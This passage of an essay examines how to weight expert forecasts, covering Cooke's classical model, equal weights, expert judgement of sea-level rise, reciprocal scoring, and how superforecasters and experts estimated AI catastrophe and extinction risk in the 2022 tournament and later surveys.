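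AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and that the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasters therefore did not have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk or predict anything about 2100.

### Cooke's classical model

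Tetlock's project could score its forecasters on the kind of question it was meant to answer. But specialists often face questions that can't be scored in time, such as how much a new chemical harms people. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for these cases that he calls the classical model. It is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists when data are scarce.

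The experts answer the target questions, which are the ones that matter, and about ten seed questions from their own field. The analysts either know the answers to the seed questions or will learn them soon. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn against general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice. Experts do no better on those than anyone else, and their scores don't predict how they do in their own field.

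For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across all the questions.

Her calibration score measures how well the answers to the seed questions fit that pattern. If s is the share of true values that fell in an interval and p is the share that should have, the analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals and multiplies the total by twice the number of questions. The score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would get a result at least that large by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

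Her information score measures how narrow her ranges are compared with an even spread over all the plausible values. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the full formulas.

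Suppose three engineers must estimate a river's highest flood in the next 50 years. They first answer ten seed questions about other rivers. The table shows how many of the ten true values fell in each of the four intervals. The information scores are made up, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Engineer | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
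| Anna | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 25% |
| Ben | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0% |

For Ben, the calculation is:

20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] ≈ 0.89

An expert whose percentages were exactly right would do at least as badly as Ben 83% of the time, so his result gives no reason to doubt his percentages. Anna's ranges contained all ten true values when they should have missed about one, so they were a little too wide. Carla's ranges were the narrowest, and they missed the true value half the time.

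Now suppose Anna's answer to the target question implies a 10% chance that a flood will top the town's levee, Ben's implies 2% and Carla's implies 30%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 14%. With performance weights, it is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. The town might build a higher levee if the estimate is 14% but not if it is 4%, although the engineers and their evidence are the same.

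### Who gets the weight

The classical model often gives most of the panel no weight. In one study, nine experts estimated what invasive species cost the Great Lakes. The seed questions were about that year's fish catches and similar figures that the government hadn't yet published. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than two in a billion, and the expert with the lowest score had given the narrowest ranges on the target questions. The model gave all the weight to two experts. Weighting all nine equally produced much the same central estimates, but the ranges were 34% wider on average.

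That panel was not unusually bad. About three-quarters of the 530 experts whom Cooke and colleagues reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Reputation doesn't seem to identify the better-calibrated experts. In six panels that Colson and Cooke describe, experts' ratings of one another correlated with publications and years of experience, but not with performance.

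However, people who judge forecasters only by measured accuracy can still disagree about who is best, because the ranking depends on which score they use. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, imagines two forecasters who each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, spreading their forecasts evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it always rains when she says 55% or more and never when she says 45% or less. Their average Brier scores are about 0.17 and 0.08, and lower is better, so the second wins easily. Cooke considers her wildly inaccurate, because it should rain on only 55% of the days when she says 55%, and she does badly on his calibration score for that reason. But anyone who has seen her record would rather have her advice, since her forecasts show exactly which days will have rain.

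### The case for equal weights

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, is the best-known critic of performance weights. He reviewed 20 years of research (Clemen, 1989) and found near-unanimous evidence that combining forecasts makes them more accurate, and that a simple average often brings most of the benefit. Weights calculated from past errors should do better in theory, but in practice they often didn't. Skill is hard to distinguish from luck when there are only a few past forecasts, and a simple average avoids this problem because it weights every expert equally.

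Earthquake researchers have a different reason for not scoring experts. In the 1980s, two large studies relied on experts to estimate the earthquake danger to nuclear plants in the central and eastern US, and their results differed a lot. The US government and the power industry asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) how to do better, and it published its procedure in 1997. Under this procedure, the experts were to represent the range of views that the informed technical community would hold if everyone in it had studied the problem.

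The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) contains the current version of the procedure. It has four levels, and the higher ones cost more and involve more people. In a typical large study, some experts argue for particular models at a workshop, while a separate team challenges them and builds a set of weighted models. The team aims to capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". A review panel follows the work throughout. Earthquake researchers in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan have also used the procedure.

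Cooke's classical model treats each expert as a hypothesis to be tested, and Carla failed the test. A SSHAC team would instead ask whether her model of the river was defensible. If it was, her 30% would stay in the range, however badly she had done on other rivers. The drawback is that a SSHAC result is hard to prove wrong. Even a range that faithfully represents a whole profession can miss the truth, because the profession may share a mistake.

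### Does the weighting work on new questions?

The classical model picks the weights that do best on the seed questions, so naturally they do well on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights also work on other questions, and whether the method encourages experts to answer each question honestly. He had a point about honesty. In the flood example, Anna could have raised her score from 0.55 to 0.68 by deliberately giving one absurd range, because her ranges would then have missed once in ten.

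Clemen tested the weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If each method were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weights to index funds, which stock-market experts never seem able to beat.

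Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why with a coin that has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert had given heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, so they are equally good and deserve equal weight. But if the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good as the second. The reweighted combination gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail. The reverse happens when the analyst removes a head. Over ten tosses, the performance-weighted forecast looks about 87 times worse than the equal-weight one.

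This objection is sound, but it doesn't fully explain why performance weights did so badly. On ten new tosses that again split evenly, the 68–32 forecast would still have done worse than equal weights, by a factor of about two. Most of the factor of 87 comes from the unfair test, and the rest comes from inferring too much from nine tosses, which was Clemen's concern.

Cooke preferred to split the seed questions in half, calculate weights from one half and test them on the other. Thirteen studies had enough questions, which gave him 26 tests, and performance weights won 20. He put the probability of at least 20 wins by luck at 0.0012, but that is the probability of at least 21. The probability of at least 20 is 0.0047, which is still small, though the two tests from each study involve the same experts and so aren't fully independent.

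Colson and Cooke then ran a larger test on 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. They calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 times. The choice of 80% helped performance weights somewhat. When Colson and Cooke averaged over training sets of every size, performance weights did better in 23 studies, which would happen by luck 1.8% of the time. But they had a good reason for choosing 80%, since weights based on only a few questions vary widely. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

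These wins are for the product of calibration and information. Equal weights scored higher on calibration alone, averaging 0.54 on the held-out questions in the 49 studies, compared with 0.43 for performance weights. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.) Performance weights won because their ranges were much narrower. Narrower ranges help someone who has to choose the size of a levee, but someone who mainly fears that an extreme value will fall outside the range could choose equal weights based on the same results.

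Scoring the experts may also matter less than asking them for ranges. Cooke and colleagues describe a question about how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, to which the answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but when the analysts combined the experts' whole distributions, the middle of the result was close to 200, whether they weighted the experts equally or by performance. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the middle estimates gave errors about 65% larger than combining the distributions with performance weights, and 46% larger than combining them with equal weights. By these figures, equal weights gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weights did.

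### Ice sheets

Climate scientists had to choose between models and expert judgment when predicting how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would raise sea levels. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, projected that seas would rise 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. That range left out any future speeding up of the ice's flow into the ocean, one of the main reasons for worry, because no model could predict it reliably.

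Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, asked specialists instead. They invited 26; 14 answered in 2010, and 13 answered again in 2012. Using Cooke's method, they estimated that the ice sheets would add 29 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Adding melting glaciers and the expansion of warming water gave a total of about 62 cm for a mid-range emissions scenario, and a range of 33 to 132 cm after allowing for uncertainty and other scenarios. A rival type of model, which extrapolates from the past relationship between temperature and sea level, gave a central estimate of 90 cm for the same mid-range scenario. The experts' judgements therefore implied a greater rise than the IPCC had projected, but a smaller one than these models did.

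The choice of weights can change which explanation a panel favors. In one question, Bamber and Aspinall asked experts in 2010 and 2012 how likely it was that recent ice loss was part of a long-term trend rather than natural variability. With equal weights, the average answer was about 60% in both years. With performance weights, it was 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012, so the 2010 panel's average fell from above 50% to below it.

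The performance weights were not clearly the better guide. They rested on four seed questions, fewer than Bamber and Aspinall would have liked. Colson and Cooke's data list 11 scored quantities for this study, presumably because some questions covered several ice sheets. In the test with 80% of the seed questions, this was one of seven studies out of 33 in which equal weights did better.

In its next report, in 2013, the IPCC included more of the ice's movement and raised its projection of sea-level rise under high emissions to between 52 and 98 cm by 2100. It based this range on models of physical processes and called it "likely", meaning it had at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. It added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea further, probably by no more than several tenths of a metre.

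Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, repeated the exercise with a new panel and more seed questions. For a high-emissions scenario, their 90% range included a total rise of more than 2 metres by 2100, which they point out is more than twice the IPCC's upper figure. Part of the difference arises because the top of the IPCC's "likely" range has about a 17% chance of being exceeded, compared with 5% for the top of a 90% range. Aspinall mainly objected to the IPCC's choice of range. He said in a University of Bristol news release that concentrating on what is likely "may be misleading", because people who build sea defences need to know about the worst cases.

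In 2021 the IPCC accepted part of this. Its main projection for very high emissions, 63 to 101 cm, still used only processes that it thought scientists understood reasonably well. It also gave a second, "low confidence" range, which drew on the 2019 panel and a model of collapsing ice cliffs, and said that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 couldn't be ruled out. Readers can choose between the ranges depending on whether they accept expert judgment or trust only well-tested models, and they can see that much of the gap comes from what each range includes.

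The experts also helped identify the sources of the uncertainty. In *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) traced most of the uncertainty for this century to surface melting in Greenland and to the floating shelves that hold back Antarctica's ice. Researchers can measure both, even if they disagree with the experts' percentages.

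### From the seed questions to the real one

All of these tests use experts' performance on some seed questions to predict their performance on others. Performance weighting also assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will do well on the target question. Researchers can rarely check this, because they turn to experts when no answer is available. According to Colson and Cooke, only two of the 45 studies in Cooke's first collection had targets whose true values were later observed. None of the 33 newer studies did.

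There is good evidence for the first half of the assumption, that experts differ in skill and not just in luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each of 49 panels 1,000 times, so that an invented expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another person's answer to the second. If luck explained the differences between experts, real panels would look like shuffled ones. In 20 panels, the real average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would have produced two or three such panels. The researchers estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

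Weights carry over to new questions best when the panel includes a very well-calibrated expert. In the 49 studies, the performance-weighted forecast typically scored 2.1 times as high as the equal-weight forecast on held-out questions if the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and only 1.2 times as high if it wasn't. The numbers of experts and seed questions made less difference. But having more seed questions doesn't guarantee stable weights. The 2019 ice-sheet study had 16, and when the researchers recalculated the weights from different sets of 13, seven of its 20 experts had all the weight with some sets and none with others.

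The seed questions also have to resemble the target questions, which raises the reference class problem again. Colson and Cooke warn that others in the field will reject the weights if they doubt that the seed questions test the right ability.

Some subjects may not suit the method. Colson and Cooke think it works best for quantities that people could measure in principle but not in practice, and for which related measurements exist, such as a new substance's toxicity to humans. They think it is useless for questions about the behaviour of a god, because nobody has relevant expertise or data. They add that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on people's choices, as the outcome of AI development presumably does.

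## What happened when forecasters with track records debated AI experts?

In 2022, Philip Tetlock's research team brought proven forecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to see whether argument would move either side, since no seed question can show who is right about human extinction. Participants debated for months and could earn money for persuading others, but the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

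### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute, which published the results, has reported both 89 superforecasters and 80 experts and the reverse, but its later accounts, including one it wrote with Bridget Williams, use the first split. The experts mostly worked in universities, research labs and think tanks. Only some specialised in AI, and others studied dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics.

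Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online within their own groups. Next, the organisers merged the groups so that the two sides could argue, and finally each team read another team's reasoning. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the tournament had 59 questions and that people typically spent dozens of hours on it.

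The organisers offered prizes for written arguments that persuaded other people and made their forecasts more accurate. They also wanted to pay for accurate forecasts, but answers to questions about dates after 2030 would come too late, so for those questions they paid people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say.

### Eight times apart

The table gives each group's median probability for events by 2100. The expert medians in the AI rows come from AI experts, and those in the other two rows come from experts of every kind.

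| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The last row is easy to mistake for an estimate about AI. Even Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, quotes it as an AI estimate at one point in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

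Estimates varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor compared the most worried quarter of the AI experts with the least worried quarter of the superforecasters and found a gap of at least a hundredfold, compared with eightfold between the group medians. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction through AI by 2030 was one in a million.

The two groups differed more on AI than on any other risk in percentage points, but AI doesn't stand out when the gaps are measured as ratios. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that the experts' median estimate for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55%, over seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some of the gap on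 AI therefore probably comes from people's general views of how fragile the world is, or from how they handle very small probabilities, rather than from their beliefs about AI in particular.

The superforecasters didn't treat 0.38% as negligible. When the organisers asked how people would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when superforecasters divided an imaginary $50 billion from scratch in a survey after the tournament, they put nuclear weapons first.

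### What they argued about

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The sceptics said that AI progress had fallen short of predictions before, that the methods of 2022 might not lead to human-level AI, and that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult. The question defined extinction as any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors, and one team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in tribes without outside contact. The worried side pointed to how fast AI was improving and to the chance that it would design a deadly pathogen.

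One team took a frequentist approach in its summary, arguing directly from the base rate that near-extinction was very improbable even on the most generous reading of the record. The argument about remote tribes instead concerns the practical difficulty of hunting people down, and a Bayesian could use it just as well. It also doesn't apply to a takeover that leaves most people alive, an outcome the extinction question didn't cover.

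Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that many of his colleagues suspected AI was going through another round of hype. He said that anyone who followed the subject through headlines would have seen 75 years in which advanced AI always looked about 30 years away. This is also a base rate, but it comes from past predictions about AI rather than past disasters. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI was about how powerful it would become this century.

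The survey after the tournament supports his view. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, with AGI defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much. The survey also covered transformative AI, defined as any AI that lifts world output at least 15% above its previous yearly record.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
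|---|---|---|---|
| Through AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Only about 20 AI experts answered these questions, so the exact ratios mean little. (The first row differs from the main results because fewer people took the survey.) But the gap shrinks a lot once both sides assume powerful AI and look a century further ahead. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous rather than about what a probability is.

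### Paying people to predict each other

The payment scheme for distant dates is called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* to divide people with strong records into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. The idea is that if you expect the other group to look for the truth, your best way to predict their answers is to look for it too. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

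The scheme can go wrong if people expect little effort from each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all do no work and say zero. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. To rule out the last two outcomes, the paper assumes that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

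That last assumption fails for AI extinction. People who have studied the subject for years still give estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds, so a participant who wants the prize has to work out what the others believe, whatever the research shows.

The paper also has a small model of a forecaster who cares about the truth, with weight α, and about the prize for matching others, with weight π. The best number for her to report is:

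(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others) ÷ (α + π)

If a participant thinks the others have equally good evidence, she expects their average to equal her own estimate and reports that estimate honestly. If she expects their average to differ from hers, the scheme rewards her for guessing the consensus. Suppose she believes the risk is 10% and expects the others to average 1%. She reports 5.5% if she cares equally about the prize and the truth, and 1.9% if the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth.

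She also has a reason to ignore anything that only she knows. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it still has to convince the rest of the team. Karger and colleagues also admit, as Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, that if a tournament contains many poor forecasters, the good ones will predict a poor answer and everyone will settle on it.

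The paper tested the scheme on questions whose answers could later be checked. The 1,284 participants, randomly divided into three groups, forecast things like oil prices, the weather and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges, paying for accuracy worked slightly better.

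So asking people to predict a good panel's forecasts can motivate them about as well as asking them to predict actual outcomes. The panel in this experiment was good, since the superforecasters beat all three groups on the main measure. But people disagree about whether superforecasters are a good panel for questions about the year 2100.

The tournament used a modified version of reciprocal scoring that avoids part of the consensus problem. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Only their predictions of others' answers counted towards the reciprocal score, so nobody had to move their own forecast towards the crowd's to earn more. But the score also didn't directly reward them for making their own forecast accurate.

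In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median for an AI catastrophe was 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the world, this is evidence for the low estimates. However, the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may have already known their friends' opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no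 correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so actual accuracy so far doesn't favor either the low or the high estimates.

### Why so few people moved

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active ones. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". Problems with the debate itself would have kept the two sides from agreeing anyway, so the result doesn't show that they had incompatible standards of evidence.

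Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described problems with the debate. One often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Another had never known anyone to change their mind on such a complex subject in a comment thread, and wished for live calls. McCluskey thought the organisers asked each person to concentrate on too many questions, at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

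The quality of the discussion also varied. One member reported that only about a third of their group joined in, and that one of those who did believed humanity can't go extinct unless God decides to end the world. Others gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right because the later deadline includes the earlier one. But better engagement might not have narrowed the disagreement much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up on AI in which the two sides put the probability of existential catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%.

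The experts were volunteers and not typical of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, since most people with demanding jobs wouldn't spend months debating existential risks with strangers. Both problems probably raised the experts' median estimate, but nobody knows by how much.

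The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a public survey alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the public's median changed by a factor of 750,000, and even a small fraction of that effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups. The briefing material on AI may also have influenced people, since four of the seven earlier estimates it listed were 5%.

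A strong forecasting record doesn't guarantee a low estimate either, so people who rely on track records can find very different numbers. Samotsvety, the team that Alexander admires, put the chance of AI taking over by 2100 at 25%, if no other catastrophe came first. Takeover is a broader event than extinction, which explains part of the difference from 0.38%. Samotsvety also has more ties to effective altruism than most forecasting groups do, and most of its members had read Carlsmith's report.

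### A standing panel

The tournament's forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey about AI due to run for three years. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also answer the same questions.

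LEAP is a survey, not a debate. Its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), while tournament participants spent dozens of hours.

The two groups made similar forecasts about AI progress. In the first three surveys, superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts in 69% of forecasts, expected less progress in 26% and expected more in 4%. For example, they thought robotaxis would handle 8% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the experts said 20%. But they expected newly approved drugs discovered by AI to earn a much larger share of sales in 2040 than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same pattern in the fourth survey.

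The institute initially and mistakenly reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's own panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how the answers to these two questions can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 20% would wrongly see it if it didn't. The expert's answer to the survey question should then be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

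The institute had chosen this wording so that it could score the answers even if people in 2030 still disagreed about how fast AI had progressed. It changed the text of its report, but nobody can tell how many panellists had misread the question. At least one superforecaster said he had. Like reciprocal scoring, asking people to predict what a panel would say made the answers harder to interpret, although it made them easier to score.

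### The superforecasters move further

In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, about how large AI's effects on society would be by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took both surveys:

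| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months, the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended slightly above where the experts had started. The gap narrowed by more than half. But 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

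On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for AI that can complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median year for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

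The superforecasters revised their forecasts more than the AI experts did, which is some evidence against the idea that their method had fixed their views. If they had expected slow progress because AI had so often disappointed people, then a run of fast progress should have changed their minds, and to some extent it did. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while AI experts had come closer, so the superforecasters had more to correct.

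Method may still have affected what it took to persuade the superforecasters. Months of argument in 2022 changed hardly anyone's mind, whereas visible progress did change some, as one would expect of people who trust records more than reasoning. But a Bayesian who started with a low estimate of AI's potential would also have raised it after seeing the same progress. Some superforecasters may also have just moved towards the experts, since the institute publishes each survey's results. The figures can't separate these explanations, and they measure how much AI is expected to change society, not how dangerous it will be.

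### Harm and catastrophe

The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran in May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. On this question the superforecasters were more worried than the experts, with a median of 70% against 62%. Panellists mostly had in mind AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Infrastructure failures and cyberattacks have happened many times without AI, so even someone who insists on precedents can give this kind of harm a high probability.

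For an AI catastrophe, the experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI develops up to 2030:

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that, without either assumption, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts these estimates with Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction, although Amodei hadn't named a specific event.

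The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The LEAP experts gave a lower probability, even when they assumed rapid progress. This gap is more likely to come from surveying different people than from four years of fast progress reassuring experts. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's included many effective altruists. The two groups also answered under different conditions, so the difference between their estimates isn't good evidence of a trend.

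The written summary of the 2026 survey gives median estimates of catastrophe only for experts, so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters' estimates rose along with their expectations of AI. Their answers after the 2022 tournament suggest how much a change in those expectations alone could raise their estimates. They put the chance of extinction through AI at 0.225%, and the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. A superforecaster who held both views and then became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would end up at 1%. The AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption, so even if both groups expected faster progress, they would still disagree unless one side also changed its mind about how dangerous AGI would be.

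## Does short-term accuracy show whose long-term estimate to trust?

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament didn't persuade each other about extinction. They also answered shorter-term questions, 38 of which had known answers by the summer of 2025. The two groups were almost equally accurate on those 38, so even someone who trusts track records would have little reason to prefer one group's estimate for 2100.

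### The first 38 answers

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored everyone's forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. (Other accounts give a total of 59, presumably because they don't count each deadline separately.) The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. It is roughly the difference between finishing 50th and finishing 43rd in a field of 100. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

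The near-tie hides differences between subjects. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what actually happened, but the superforecasters' were lower:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
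| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in AI too, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

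The same improvement in language models lay behind all four AI outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence for the experts than four independent outcomes would be. Dividing the experts' probability of each outcome by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes count as a single event, a Bayesian who had considered the two groups equally likely to be right about the pace of AI would now favour the experts by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios, as if the outcomes were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

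Benjamin Todd's scoring of more recent forecasts supports the same conclusion. The heads of AI companies did best. They were slightly too optimistic, but Todd says that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what they promised within six would have done pretty well. Anyone who goes by track records on AI alone would therefore have to listen to people like Dario Amodei, who gives a 25% chance of things going really badly. The obvious objection is that these people can see unreleased models and have products to sell, and that their record is about how capable AI becomes, which is only part of the question of whether it kills anyone.

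### Rules that beat the forecasters

Individual participants failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute thinks this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

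The no-change rule predicts every year that humanity will survive, so it would be right every year until an extinction. Its success on the 38 questions is therefore no evidence about the risk of extinction by 2100. The same doubt applies to a person who scored well mainly by expecting things to stay as they were.

### What a zero correlation can show

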